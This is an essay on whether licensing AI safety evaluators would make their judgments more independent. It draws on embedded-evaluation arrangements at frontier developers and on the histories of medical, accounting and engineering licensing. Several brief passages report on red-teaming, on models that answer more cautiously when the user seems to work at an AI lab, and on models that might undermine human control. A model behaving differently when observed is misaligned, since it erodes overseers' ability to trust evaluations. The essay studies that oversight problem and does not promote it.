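# Would a licensed profession of AI evaluators strengthen independent safety judgment?

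## What would it mean to license AI evaluators?

An AI evaluator is a person or organisation that tests an AI system, or checks the safety practices of the company that built it, and reports a judgment. The judgments that matter most concern frontier developers, the few companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google among them) that build the most capable general-purpose models. Outsiders cannot see how these companies train, guard and use their models, so governments, customers and the public must rely on someone who has. For most of the field's short history, anyone could do this work. There was no entrance exam, and no professional body could expel a person for doing it badly. Some laws and proposals of 2025 and 2026 would change this by making evaluation a registered or licensed occupation, somewhat like medicine and accountancy.

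Most evaluators need a developer's permission to do in-depth work. The hope is that belonging to a profession would make them more willing to give that developer unwelcome findings.

### What evaluators do, and for whom

Much of an evaluator's work is testing. In a capability test, the evaluator checks whether a model, when pushed, can do things like break into a computer network or carry out AI research unaided. In a safeguard test, also called red-teaming, the evaluator attacks the protections around the model, for instance by trying to talk it into giving instructions for a weapon. Evaluators also look for bad tendencies that a model may show without provocation, such as deceiving users.

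Other work is closer to an audit, an examination against stated claims or standards that ends in a reported conclusion. A developer may write a risk report or a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use), and the evaluator checks whether the argument holds. For example, METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* in 2026. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of mid-July was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

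An evaluator can examine the company as well as the model, including how much its monitoring covers, who can halt a release, and what staff do when a model misbehaves. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field as of December 2025 and found comparatively little work of this kind. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues for more of it, because a misaligned model could do serious damage while only the company's staff are using it, long before release, and a test of the finished product would come too late.

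Developers' own safety teams have the most access to models but are the least independent. Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on these teams to narrow their scope or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule. Government institutes, chiefly the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested models before release and found problems that developers then fixed. Companies take part in this testing voluntarily.

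Independent research organisations make up another group. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun receiving "employee-like" access. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a non-profit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that studies the inner workings of models) as its first on-site evaluators. Large commercial firms have also entered the field. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the consultancy will red-team models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such capacity over five years.

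Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* shows how much an outsider has to ask for. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff may use a handful of OpenAI models, at least one of them internal-only. They may read the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and review selected internal tests, transcripts and safety-case documents. OpenAI supplies the computing power, devices and desks, approves each member of the team, and decides on any request for more. Transluce takes no payment. It says the arrangement is not comparable to employee-level access, and NPR, in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), likewise judged the programme much more restrictive than the one Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. Access to models and documents may not be enough in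 any case. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, as saying that auditors "need access to people, primarily".

Evaluators are usually classified by their relationship to the company they assess. Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025), in *Going pro?*, call an assessment first-party when a company examines its own products, second-party when the examiner has a contract with the company, and third-party when the examiner has none, for example because a government appointed it. By that test, the evaluators now working inside frontier developers are second-party, paid or not, because they get access through an agreement with the company. But much of the field, including Brundage and colleagues, calls them third-party. This looser usage hides their dependence on the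 developer, which can decline to renew an access agreement as easily as it can stop paying a fee.

### A licence and its weaker relatives

A licence is legal permission that a person must have to do certain work. A doctor needs one to treat patients, gets it after passing examinations, and can lose it for misconduct. Registration only puts a person or business on an official list. Someone opening a café in England must register with the local council, but the council sets no cooking test and cannot refuse. Certification tells customers that a person has met a standard, but it isn't required to do the work. In most American states, car mechanics can take certification exams but may work without passing them. Accreditation applies to the organisations that do the checking. Organic vegetables in a British shop carry a certifier's mark, and UKAS, the national accreditation body, checks that the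 certifier is competent to give it.

Proposals for AI evaluators draw on all four. California's scheme for AI auditors is a registry, and the UK has begun with a consortium; neither is a licence. Brundage and colleagues want auditing organisations to be accredited and overseen by an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke their accreditation. They model this overseer on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the US body that supervises the auditors of listed companies. If a law then barred unaccredited organisations from auditing, accreditation would in effect be a licence.

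A scheme that accredits only organisations may do little for an individual evaluator who wants to object, because the firm can dismiss that person and keep its accreditation. A licence held by the individual, like an engineer's, stays with them when they change jobs.

### Where independent judgment can fail

Independence here means that evaluators can choose what to examine, reach a conclusion and report it without influence from the party they examine. For an independent judgment to reach the public, an evaluator must be able to find a problem, willing to conclude that it is one, and free to report it, and a licence would affect each of these conditions differently. If any of them fails, outsiders don't hear about the problem and usually cannot tell which condition failed.

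Finding a problem takes skill, access and methods that work. According to Brundage and colleagues, most evaluators in December 2025 could only send a model questions and read its answers. Even with better access, they would need reliable evaluations, which the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes as notoriously difficult to build because it is hard to measure what assessors want to measure. Models' behavior may also make evaluation harder. Transluce reported in August 2026 that frontier models behave differently depending on who the user seems to be, and answer more cautiously when the user seems to work at an AI lab. The effects were small on average, but Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that the field does not really know how to solve the problem.

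A licensing exam could keep incompetent people out of this work. It would not by itself give evaluators access to developers' systems, though a law requiring a licensed evaluator's report could also require developers to grant that access. The drawback is that an exam needs a syllabus, and methods in this field change faster than syllabuses do. Some of the 15 practitioners and experts whom Groves and colleagues interviewed felt that standards already tend to constrain assurance work and its results. An exam would also reduce the already small number of people available to do evaluations. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert to match every role on the development team, so auditors would have to recruit the same people whom developers want to hire.

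An evaluator's willingness to judge independently is harder to see. Much of the evidence about frontier models supports more than one reading, and an evaluator who depends on a developer's goodwill can choose the more favourable one without lying. Money is the obvious influence. METR has accepted no funding from AI companies, though it uses significant amounts of free model time from them. Social ties can also influence evaluators. Chiodo describes auditors who get a badge and a desk, go to Friday drinks and find that the staff have become almost friends; Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle, calls the setup "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Evaluators have tried to set some limits themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators to keep full editorial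 control. It also rules out ownership by frontier developers, other significant business with them, and any reward that depends on the findings.

A licence would work on willingness by giving the evaluator something to lose. Suppose a soft conclusion would bring favours from the client worth G, in future contracts, continued access or a job. Suppose the licence is worth L over the rest of a career, and a board would detect the lapse and withdraw the licence with probability p. On self-interest alone, giving way pays whenever

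G > p × L.

In frontier AI, p is likely to be low, because errors may not show for years and, where methods are unsettled, a board can hardly prove that choosing the more lenient reading was misconduct. A high L has a drawback too. A licence is worth more when fewer people hold one, so the barrier that makes losing it a serious threat also keeps newcomers out. A licensee with a great deal to lose may also protect the licence by following approved procedure to the letter, even when a hunch points somewhere else. The inequality leaves out pride, training and the opinion of colleagues, which defenders of professions would put first and which could keep an evaluator from yielding to pressure even where p is close to zero.

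Evaluators' freedom to speak currently depends mostly on their contracts, and those of autumn 2026 vary considerably. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but made no redactions. It did redact METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could state its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them, on the ground that it could speed up other developers. METR was able to disclose this removal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes similar permission, to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, as an essential part of Apollo's agreement with OpenAI. Transluce has a similar right,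 but it may not publish any results about OpenAI's internal-only models.

A licence could strengthen an evaluator's position if it came with a legal duty to report that no contract could waive. Evaluators who spoke up would then be obeying the law, whereas today they might be breaching an agreement. But professionals also owe their clients confidentiality, and a licensing board that enforced confidentiality more strictly than candour would give developers another way to keep evaluators quiet.

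### Signs that an examiner has contradicted a client

Nobody can observe independence directly, so a comparison of professions has to rely on recorded acts. The most common is an adverse finding, a reported conclusion that the client would rather not see, such as a failed test or an auditor's qualified opinion. METR's remark about the early-warning threshold, made without a licence, is a mild adverse finding because it did not change the overall verdict of low risk.

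A refusal to sign has more force when the client needs the signature. If a building authority will not accept drawings without an engineer's seal, the engineer can hold up construction by withholding it. An AI evaluator's refusal has that force only if a law, an insurer or a customer requires the report. Resignation is credible because the person who resigns gives up a good deal, but someone who leaves without giving reasons tells the public little and may be replaced by someone more compliant.

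The remaining sign is a report to an authority, in which the examiner takes a concern about the client to a regulator or another public body. Under its agreement with OpenAI, Transluce first raises disagreements with a contact person at OpenAI. It can then take them to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings. The committee is an independent overseer on paper, but it is part of the client's own structure, so a complaint to it would not count as a report to an authority.

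Counts of such acts can mislead. A profession may report few adverse findings because it is timid or because its clients have few faults, and a rise after a licensing law may show only that practitioners have started protecting themselves from blame. Counts also miss faults that clients quietly fix before publication, as developers did after the government institutes' tests. Better evidence comes from comparing examiners who had similar clients, or from checking whether anyone gave a warning about clients that later failed.

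### Four answers

Opinion on licensing falls roughly into four camps. The most hopeful view is that a licence strengthens independence by giving evaluators shared standards and a standing that no single client can take away. A second camp would support licensing only alongside other rules. Brundage and colleagues are close to this position, pairing accreditation with disclosure of financial ties, cooling-off periods between industry and audit jobs, and a search for ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Groves and colleagues also conclude that accreditation would not solve every problem. A third camp thinks licensing is premature. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects to auditing in general on the grounds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems would try to undermine human control.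 The objection also applies to licensing, because an examining board would need such methods to test candidates on. The last camp fears that a licence would entrench insiders. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, looks at the twelve member organisations of the AI Evaluator Forum and finds recurring names on their boards and, with a few exceptions, roots in money from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in catastrophic risks from AI. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some evaluators have come under attack for those ties. If the same circle wrote the entrance exam, critics whom no developer has ever invited in might also be denied a licence.

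## How did doctors, accountants and engineers win their authority?

In 1870 only a few American states regulated doctors, and none regulated accountants or engineers. By 1950 all 48 states regulated all three, according to Law and Kim (2004), *Specialization and Regulation*. Scholars disagree about why, which matters for AI evaluators because each explanation implies something different about when a professional will contradict a client.

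### Three explanations of professional power

The oldest explanation treats professions as guardians of a public-service ethic. Talcott Parsons, a Harvard sociologist, argued in *The Professions and Social Structure* (1939) that doctors and shopkeepers both want success, meaning real achievement and recognition for it, but pursue it under different rules. He did not think doctors were more generous people. Society expects a shopkeeper to advertise and to turn away a customer who won't pay, and expects a doctor to do neither. A doctor who follows these rules gains standing among colleagues, so disinterested conduct is also in the doctor's own interest. *Professions*, an encyclopedia article in the same tradition, defines a profession partly by its having some institutional means of directing its members' competence to socially responsible uses.

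On this account, professionals will contradict a client as long as their colleagues reward sound work more than the client can reward compliance. Parsons thought that only a "rather precarious balance of social forces" kept the occupational rules in place. He described how ordinary people drift into "commercialism" when good work goes unrecognised and poor work is rewarded. He also noticed that in companies and government offices, people's loyalty to someone who has treated them well gradually displaces the duties of their post. Chiodo has much the same worry about auditors who befriend a company's staff.

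By the 1970s many sociologists had grown sceptical of the idea that professions owed their authority to serving the public. Eliot Freidson argued in *Profession of Medicine* (1970) that a profession differs from other occupations in its right to control its own work, which it gets by persuading the state and powerful patrons. Claims about ethics and long training help to persuade them, whether or not the claims are true. Magali Sarfatti Larson's *The Rise of Professionalism* (1977) described a "professional project" in which an occupation converts scarce knowledge into income and status. The occupation standardises its training so that buyers can recognise what they are getting, then asks the state to keep out anyone without it.

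Closing a market in this way could make practitioners more independent as a by-product, since someone with few competitors can afford to lose a client. But it only keeps outsiders away, so licensed members may still undercut one another for the same large client. A profession run for its members' income also has little reason to punish those who please the best-paying customers. Freidson later became more sympathetic, and his *Professionalism: The Third Logic* (2001) defended professional control of work, including protected markets, against both commerce and bureaucracy.

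Andrew Abbott's *The System of Professions* (1988) focuses on the work that professions do. Abbott uses "jurisdiction" to mean an occupation's recognised control over a kind of work, such as diagnosing illness or certifying accounts. Occupations compete for jurisdiction in legislatures, courts, public opinion and the workplace, and one occupation's gain is often another's loss. His earlier article on American and English lawyers, *Jurisdictional Conflicts*, called this competition "the determining fact in the history of professions". He did not think a licence could settle it. Understanding Society's *The professions as an object of study* (2008) quotes his remark that any occupation can obtain a licence, as beauticians have, or write a code of ethics, as estate agents have. He thought an occupation keeps its jurisdiction through abstract knowledge, which it can use to redefine problems and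 take over new ones.

If Abbott is right, independence depends partly on whether clients can take their work elsewhere. A company that dislikes an AI evaluator's verdict might turn to a consultancy, a law firm or an accountant, each of which has some claim to be competent to assess AI. California's scheme for AI auditors already has an exemption for accountants. An occupation that is still competing for work also has to please whoever assigns it.

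### Medicine

In medicine, doctors themselves asked for licensing. Through the Civil War, anyone in America could practise. Mohr estimates in *Tell Me Mohr*, an excerpt from his history *Licensed to Practice*, that between two thirds and three quarters of physicians were "Regulars", who followed the therapies taught in the oldest medical schools. They competed with Homoeopaths, who gave minutely diluted remedies, with Eclectics, who favoured herbs, and with many bonesetters, faith healers and sellers of salves. Leading Regulars founded the American Medical Association (AMA) in 1847, at first to improve medical schools, and through it they pressed for compulsory licences based on scientific education.

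Legislatures kept refusing the Regulars, who blamed popular hostility to monopolies and elites. Mohr thinks the Regulars failed mainly because they could not show that their patients did any better. Homoeopaths had the better record in the epidemics of the 1840s and 1850s, and delegates to the AMA's conventions were still endorsing therapeutic bleeding in 1881.

West Virginia passed its licensing law the same year. James Reeves, an authority on typhoid who had helped found the state's medical society, lobbied for the law and then took one of the six seats on the board that enforced it, according to the Neal Museum's *James Reeves and the Professionalization of Medicine* (2024). A doctor could qualify by holding a diploma from a "reputable" college, having practised in the state for ten years, or passing an examination. In its first year the board licensed 843 physicians; the 1880 census had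 counted 939 in the state. Most of those licensed qualified by diploma or long practice, so the licence initially changed little for doctors already at work.

It did change things for Frank Dent, who had practised for six years and held a diploma from an Eclectic college in Cincinnati that the board would not accept as reputable. A jury convicted him of practising without a certificate, and the court fined him $50. He appealed, arguing that the state had taken away his livelihood without due process of law, but the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously ruled against him in *Dent v. West Virginia* (1889). Justice Stephen Field reasoned that everyone may need a physician but "comparatively few can judge" a physician's learning and skill, so patients have to rely on a licence issued by people who can. A state could therefore demand any qualification that suited the work and that a person could get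 by reasonable study.

The statute required a diploma from a reputable college in whatever school of medicine the applicant belonged to, so on paper it was neutral between Regulars and their rivals. But Regulars ran the board that decided which colleges were reputable. A board that licensed AI evaluators would have similar power if it could decide whose training or past work counted.

The court's opinion addressed competence but not independence from patients. Mohr notes that the law already let lawyers collect their fees whether they won or lost, and that leading Regulars wanted the same freedom from responsibility for outcomes. That freedom bears on independence because payment for effort protects a professional who has to deliver bad news. The AI Evaluator Forum's rule against rewards that depend on findings has the same purpose.

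The number and training of doctors changed more after 1900. The AMA's education council asked the Carnegie Foundation to study medical schools, and the foundation sent Abraham Flexner, a former schoolmaster with no medical degree, to inspect 155 of them. In *Medical Education in the United States and Canada* (1910), he assessed each one and condemned many as businesses that lived off students' fees. More than half of the American schools had merged or closed by 1935, according to the PA History Society's *Flexner Report*. Five of the seven schools that trained Black doctors were among those that closed.

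Paul Starr's *The Social Transformation of American Medicine* (1982) gives Flexner less credit. The number of medical schools had already dropped from 162 in 1906 to 131 in 1910, because state boards kept raising their requirements and weaker schools could not afford to meet them. Starr also doubts that licensing alone made doctors powerful. As science and diagnosis improved, people came to trust medicine, and doctors used that trust to gain control over hospitals, drugs and their own market.

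His account also explains how doctors gained some independence from patients. A nineteenth-century doctor who relied on patients' goodwill for a living had to humour them. As hospitals and specialists multiplied, doctors depended more on colleagues for referrals and access to hospital beds, and less on any one patient. This made it easier to give unwelcome advice, but it also made doctors more vulnerable to one another. Dolin, a physician and law professor who reviewed Mohr's book, describes how medical societies shut out osteopaths for more than a decade after the Pentagon had accepted them as fully qualified. He thinks the original fight over licensing was about economics and prestige, and disputes Mohr's view that restrictive licensing eventually led to better treatment.

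### Accountancy

In 1896, after a campaign by accountants' societies, New York passed the country's first law establishing the title of certified public accountant. The law created a certification, which reserved the title but let anyone do the work. Candidates took exams in the theory of accounts, practical accounting, auditing and commercial law, though established practitioners could apply to skip them.

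They also had to be American citizens or intend to become so. Much of their competition came from British chartered accountants, whom London investors sent over to check on their money. Wisconsin's 1913 law also had a citizenship rule. *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States* (Carollo, Hicks and colleagues, 2025) quotes a historian who thinks such rules were important in protecting the young American profession from its British counterpart. This episode fits Larson's account well.

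Training gave accountants more useful skills than it gave the doctors of 1881. Double-entry bookkeeping was centuries old, and an auditor could check a ledger against receipts, bank balances and cash in the safe. But accountants lacked agreed rules for valuing a company's assets or measuring its profit, so two honest auditors could approve quite different figures for the same firm.

The certificate did not oblige any company to hire an auditor. Many large companies hired one anyway, but Congress mandated audits only in response to the stock market crash of 1929. The Securities Act of 1933 required companies offering new securities to the public to file accounts certified by an independent accountant. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the Securities and Exchange Commission and let it require audited annual reports from companies listed on an exchange.

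Some senators had wondered whether the government should audit companies itself. Arthur Carter, president of New York's society of certified accountants, argued at a Senate hearing in April 1933 that private practitioners should do it. When Senator Alben Barkley asked him who audited the auditors, Carter answered, "Our conscience." Congress gave the work to the profession and left companies to choose and pay their auditors.

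These laws made independence from the client a federal legal requirement, 37 years after New York's certificate. Many accountants had long considered independence part of the job, but the legal test came from outside the profession. The Federal Trade Commission, which administered the 1933 Act in its first year, refused to treat accountants as independent if they were officers of the client or had a financial interest in it.

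Congress passed the 1933 Act while the accountants' institute and the New York Stock Exchange were still working out a short list of common accounting principles. Someone who wants to license AI evaluators now could cite this precedent, but it is imperfect because the auditors of 1933 could at least count a company's cash, even though they disagreed about how to report its profit. Evaluators have no check that direct when they judge whether a model would try to undermine human control.

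### Engineering

Leading engineers did not want licences, and the American Society of Civil Engineers at first worked to defeat licensing bills in several states, as Carollo and colleagues note. Wyoming passed the first law in 1907 because its state engineer, Clarence Johnston, asked for it. He had found that lawyers, notaries and others with no engineering training were signing as engineers on maps submitted with water rights applications. Law and Kim count only 25 states with an engineering licensing law by 1930, whereas every state had regulated physicians by 1900.

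Of the three occupations, engineering probably had the best evidence for its knowledge. Engineers could calculate the load on a beam, test the steel, and point to bridges that had stood for decades. But their clients often knew engineering too. *American Machinist*, a trade journal that Law and Kim quote, argued that a code of ethics was unnecessary because few engineers were independent consultants and the employer, often a competent engineer himself, was "the final judge of the manner in which his money shall be spent". Frontier developers are in a similar position to those employers, since they usually understand their models better than the outsiders who test them.

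Disasters made it harder to argue that the employer's judgment was enough. Just before midnight on 12 March 1928, the St. Francis Dam, north of Los Angeles, collapsed and killed more than 400 people. William Mulholland, the self-taught head of the city's water department, was responsible for its design and had looked at a new leak that day without raising an alarm. The coroner's jury concluded that no one, however eminent, should judge a great dam without a check by independent experts.

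In 1929 California's legislature began licensing civil engineers and, in a separate law, put most large dams under state supervision. The dam law addressed the jury's concern more directly, because an engineer of Mulholland's experience would very likely have qualified for a licence, and licensing him would not have required anyone else to check the dam.

The explosion in New London, Texas, was a clearer case of a client overriding professional advice. The school board had rejected its architect's plan for a central boiler and installed dozens of separate gas heaters. To save money, the school tapped an oil company's line of waste gas, which had no smell. On 18 March 1937 leaking gas exploded under the building and killed nearly 300 children and adults. That year Texas passed an engineering registration law and a rule that gas suppliers add an odour.

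A required seal gives an engineer some power against a client like that school board. But many states came to exempt engineers who work on their employer's products, which is one reason a later licence for software engineers attracted so few candidates. A similar exemption for AI would cover developers' internal safety teams.

### Did practitioners want licences to limit competition?

Economists have mostly sided with Larson. Since a 1945 study by Milton Friedman and Simon Kuznets, the usual view has been that licences exist to keep competitors out and raise practitioners' pay. Law and Kim tested this view against Justice Field's explanation, that licences are needed because buyers cannot judge what they are buying. They point out that most of the evidence for the usual view fits both explanations, since under either one practitioners will lobby for licences, fewer people will enter the trade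 and earnings will rise. The explanations differ on quality, which should improve only if licences make up for buyers' ignorance.

Law and Kim followed eleven occupations, from barbers to physicians, through the American censuses of 1880 to 1930. Engineers were among them but accountants were not. For states that had not yet licensed an occupation, they modelled the probability P of adopting a law as

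log[P / (1 − P)] = λ + θU + π(L/N) + ρ(L/N)²

where U is the share of the population living in towns and cities, and L/N is the number of practitioners per head. The practitioner numbers stand for the strength of the lobby, and the squared term allows for very large groups being harder to organise. Urban living stands for ignorance about quality. Villagers hear which doctor's patients die, and people in a big city usually don't.

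When Law and Kim pooled the occupations, the urban share of a state's population and the number of practitioners were both linked to the adoption of licensing laws. Their estimate implies that, with practitioner numbers held constant, a state whose urban share was ten percentage points higher had about 16 per cent higher odds of adopting a law. When they analysed each occupation separately, the link with urban share was clear for architects, attorneys, physicians and vets, but not for engineers.

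Law and Kim then tested whether the laws slowed the growth of each occupation. Lawmakers were more likely to license occupations that already had many members, which could distort a simple comparison, so Law and Kim predicted each law from the number of other occupations the state had licensed. They found slower growth among architects, dentists, physicians and vets, but no sign that licensing kept people out of the other seven occupations, including engineering. This fits poorly with the market-closure account, though these groups may have wanted a barrier and got a weak one.

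The medical licensing rules that most reduced the number of physicians required a four-year medical degree and two years of college before it. These rules were also the most likely to produce better doctors. States with stricter rules had fewer deaths among infants, among mothers in childbirth and from appendicitis, but no fewer from cancer, which doctors could then do little to treat. Law and Kim found no effect on physicians' incomes, but this test is weak because it covers only 1929 to 1932, when states differed on just three of the seven requirements in the study. Stricter rules were also associated with more malpractice appeals, an outcome physicians had not lobbied for. The reason may be that licensing defined a standard of care to which patients could hold a doctor.

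Law and Kim conclude that buyers' ignorance explains the early licensing laws better than market closure does, though they don't rule closure out. Even if they are right, their result only partly supports licensing AI evaluators. A patient pays the doctor and also needs help judging whether the doctor is competent. When a developer hires an evaluator, the developer pays and has the expertise to judge the work, but the public does not. If a licence certified competence, the public would know that an evaluator could find problems, but the licence would give the developer no reason to want them found.

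A larger, more recent study by Carollo and colleagues, covering laws on more than 250 occupations from 1870 to 2020, casts more doubt on practitioners' motives. States tended to regulate an occupation earlier when its mistakes could do more harm, but regulation was also more likely where immigrants were competing for the work. Across nine major occupations, the founding of a state professional association raised the chance of regulation by over 20 percentage points within five years. The effect was among the largest for accountants and absent for civil engineers, which is consistent with what their societies wanted. Urban living, Law and Kim's main sign of buyers' ignorance, was associated with slightly slower regulation before 1940, after accounting for other factors such as the number of practitioners and the laws of neighbouring states.

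They also found that milder schemes tend to become stricter. States eventually replaced more than half of their certification and registration laws with licences, and permanently repealed fewer than 5 per cent of all the policies in the data. California's registry of AI auditors could become a licensing scheme in the same way, especially if the auditors on it form an association and ask for one.

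## Does licensing raise the quality of professional judgment?

Law and Kim found that fewer patients died in states with stricter medical licensing, which is some of the better evidence that entry requirements can improve a profession's work. Economists have a theory of why this might happen, but they have long disagreed about how often it does.

### The case for a minimum standard, and against it

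George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) explains how a market can fail when sellers know the quality of what they sell and buyers don't. Akerlof used the example of used cars, but the reasoning also applies to auditors. Suppose the worst auditor would do a job for almost nothing, the best would want $90,000, and the rest are spread evenly in between. Suppose also that any auditor's work is worth one and a half times what that auditor would accept, so every job is worth doing. Clients who can't tell auditors apart will pay only what average work is worth. With everyone in the market, the average auditor would accept $45,000, so an average job is worth $67,500. Auditors who want more than that leave. The average then drops, clients cut their offer to about $50,600, and more good auditors leave. This repeats until the market collapses.

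Hayne Leland's *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979) shows how a minimum standard can stop this. If a licence shuts out the bottom third of auditors in the example, who would work for less than $30,000, the average rises to $60,000. Clients will then pay $90,000, and the best auditors stay. Leland thought standards were most likely to help where buyers care a lot about quality and have little use for a cheap, poor version. Safety evaluation seems to fit, since a bad evaluation that reassures people may be worse than none. He also warned that a profession that sets its own standard might well set it too high.

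Milton Friedman argued in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) that certification would give buyers the same information as licensing without banning anyone from practising. A client could look for the certificate or take a chance on someone cheaper. Licensing removes the cheaper option, and Friedman expected practitioners to use it to keep out competitors. Research on dentistry by the economist Morris Kleiner and Robert Kudrle supports this. They compared the teeth of new US Air Force recruits from different states and found that tougher licensing raised dentists' prices and earnings without improving dental health.

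Friedman's alternative works less well for auditors. Barrios (2021), in *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality*, points out that investors rely on accountants they do not choose and cannot hold to account. An investor who would prefer a certified auditor cannot hire one, because the company hires the auditor. The public is in the same position with AI evaluators.

Akerlof and Leland treat quality as a single quantity, but an examiner needs both skill and honesty. Linda DeAngelo, an accounting scholar, defined audit quality in 1981 as the probability that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounts and report it:

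P(breach reported) = P(discovered) × P(reported, once discovered).

An entrance exam mainly affects whether auditors can discover breaches, not whether they report them. If auditors discover 40 per cent of breaches and report half of those, the public hears about 20 per cent. Training that doubled discovery would raise this to 40 per cent. If they report only one discovery in ten, the same training raises the figure from 4 per cent to 8 per cent. An exam can test whether candidates know what an honest auditor would do, but a dishonest candidate can give the right answer. American property appraisers hold state licences, yet many have complained of lenders pressing them to reach a target value. Skill does affect reporting a little, since an auditor who is sure of a finding is harder to talk out of it.

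### A fifth year of college for accountants

By the 1980s, anyone who signed off a public company's accounts needed a licence, which had begun in 1896 as a certificate. Candidates needed 120 credit hours of college, usually four years' worth. Congress was holding hearings on why several prominent companies had failed soon after receiving clean audits. The profession's national body, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, wanted to make its own reforms before Congress imposed any. In 1988, 84 per cent of its voting members backed raising the requirement to 150 hours. Supporters said the extra year would attract better recruits, improve their writing and keep them in the profession.

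Florida introduced the rule in 1983, 14 states followed in 2000 alone, and eventually all 54 American licensing jurisdictions had it. Because states adopted the rule at different times, Barrios could compare universities in states that had it with universities in states that did not yet. He counted each university's first-time exam candidates from 1984 to 2004, allowing for differences between universities and for each one's trend. The rule cut the number of candidates by about 15 per cent. In the year before it took effect, the number rose by 21 per cent, presumably because students hurried to qualify under the old terms.

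The number of candidates who passed all four parts of the exam at one sitting fell by 10 per cent, and the number who failed all four fell by 14 per cent, a difference small enough to be chance. A useful barrier would mostly turn away weak candidates. The profession is harmed by losing people who would pass everything, and it gains nothing in return, because the exam would have kept out those who fail everything anyway. Barrios suggests that able students give up more income for a year of study, since they could be earning well elsewhere.

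He then compared careers using the online résumés of about 17,600 accountants in 11 states. Among accountants of the same sex who started work in the same year, those who had faced the rule were promoted no faster than those who had not, made partner no sooner, and stayed no longer with their employers or in public accounting. Their written job descriptions were slightly shorter and about as complex. Accountants with master's degrees were promoted faster, which suggests that the résumés can reveal differences in ability.

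These results are stronger evidence against longer general education than against licensing. Everyone in the résumé sample held the same licence, so the study cannot show what would happen if anyone could audit. The extra credits could be in almost any subject. In Oklahoma, four-year universities lobbied against a bill that would have required graduate courses, and it passed only after it was reworded to let other courses count. Promotion is a doubtful sign of independence, since an auditor who keeps an important client happy may make partner sooner than one who upsets it. Barrios did find that faster promotion and longer tenure were associated with better audits at state level, but state averages cannot show whether the same auditors stood up to their clients.

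The harms are clearer than the benefits. Sutherland's *Occupational Licensing and Minority Participation in Professional Labor Markets* (2023) found that the fall in entry was 13 per cent greater among minority candidates, and traced the difference to family income and financial aid. At least half of states are now creating routes to the licence that accept experience in place of some college credits, according to Chicago Booth's *Have We Been Overtraining Accountants*. A long degree requirement would probably do more damage in AI evaluation, where recruits are already scarce.

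### What makes a factory auditor report more

Barrios had to infer quality from careers, but *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) counts what examiners reported. It covers social auditors, who visit factories on behalf of clothing, toy and electronics brands to check for problems such as child labour, underpayment and blocked fire exits. Mistakes in this work can be lethal. In 2012, weeks after auditors had certified that a factory in Pakistan met a respected standard for working conditions, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked emergency exits.

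One of the world's largest social auditing companies supplied the data, which cover 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. Each factory had at least two audits, so Short and colleagues could compare what different teams reported at the same factory. The company assigned auditors mainly by language and availability, which makes it less likely that the best-trained auditors were sent to the worst factories. An average audit recorded 6.5 violations. The table shows the difference in recorded violations associated with each feature of an audit when the others are held constant.

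| Feature of the audit | Difference in violations reported |
|---|---|
| One more training course, for the team's best-trained member | +0.14 |
| All-female team instead of all-male | +0.35 |
| Mixed team instead of all-male | nearly +0.5 |
| A team member has audited the factory before | −0.3 |
| The factory or its agent pays, instead of the brand | −0.6 |
| A team member has a graduate degree | no clear difference |
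| More of the team trained in a particular certification standard | no clear difference |

Teams with more experienced auditors also reported more, though each further year added less.

This is the most direct evidence that training changes what examiners report. The courses that made a difference were the company's own, on skills such as interpreting national labour law and detecting a manipulated payroll. Seven more of these courses were associated with about one more violation per audit. Graduate degrees had no detectable effect, which fits Barrios's result for the fifth year of college, although only 13 per cent of teams included anyone with one. Training in the rules of a certification scheme, which is probably the closest thing in the data to studying for a licence, had no detectable effect either. For AI evaluators, a licensing board would do better to require practice in finding problems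 that a developer might miss or play down than to require a degree.

Payment had as large an effect as about four training courses. The brands nearly always decided who would pay, and the company's managers told Short and colleagues that a factory's record did not influence the choice. A tendency for better factories to pay for their own audits is therefore unlikely to explain the effect.

A count of violations cannot separate DeAngelo's two factors, finding violations and reporting them. Auditors who report fewer violations when the factory pays may be leaving some out or looking less hard. A higher count also doesn't always mean a better audit, because an inspector can raise it by writing up every trivial fault. Short and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot identify the mechanism. Still, the courses on payroll fraud probably worked mostly by helping auditors find violations, and nothing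 in the study suggests that training cancelled the effect of who paid.
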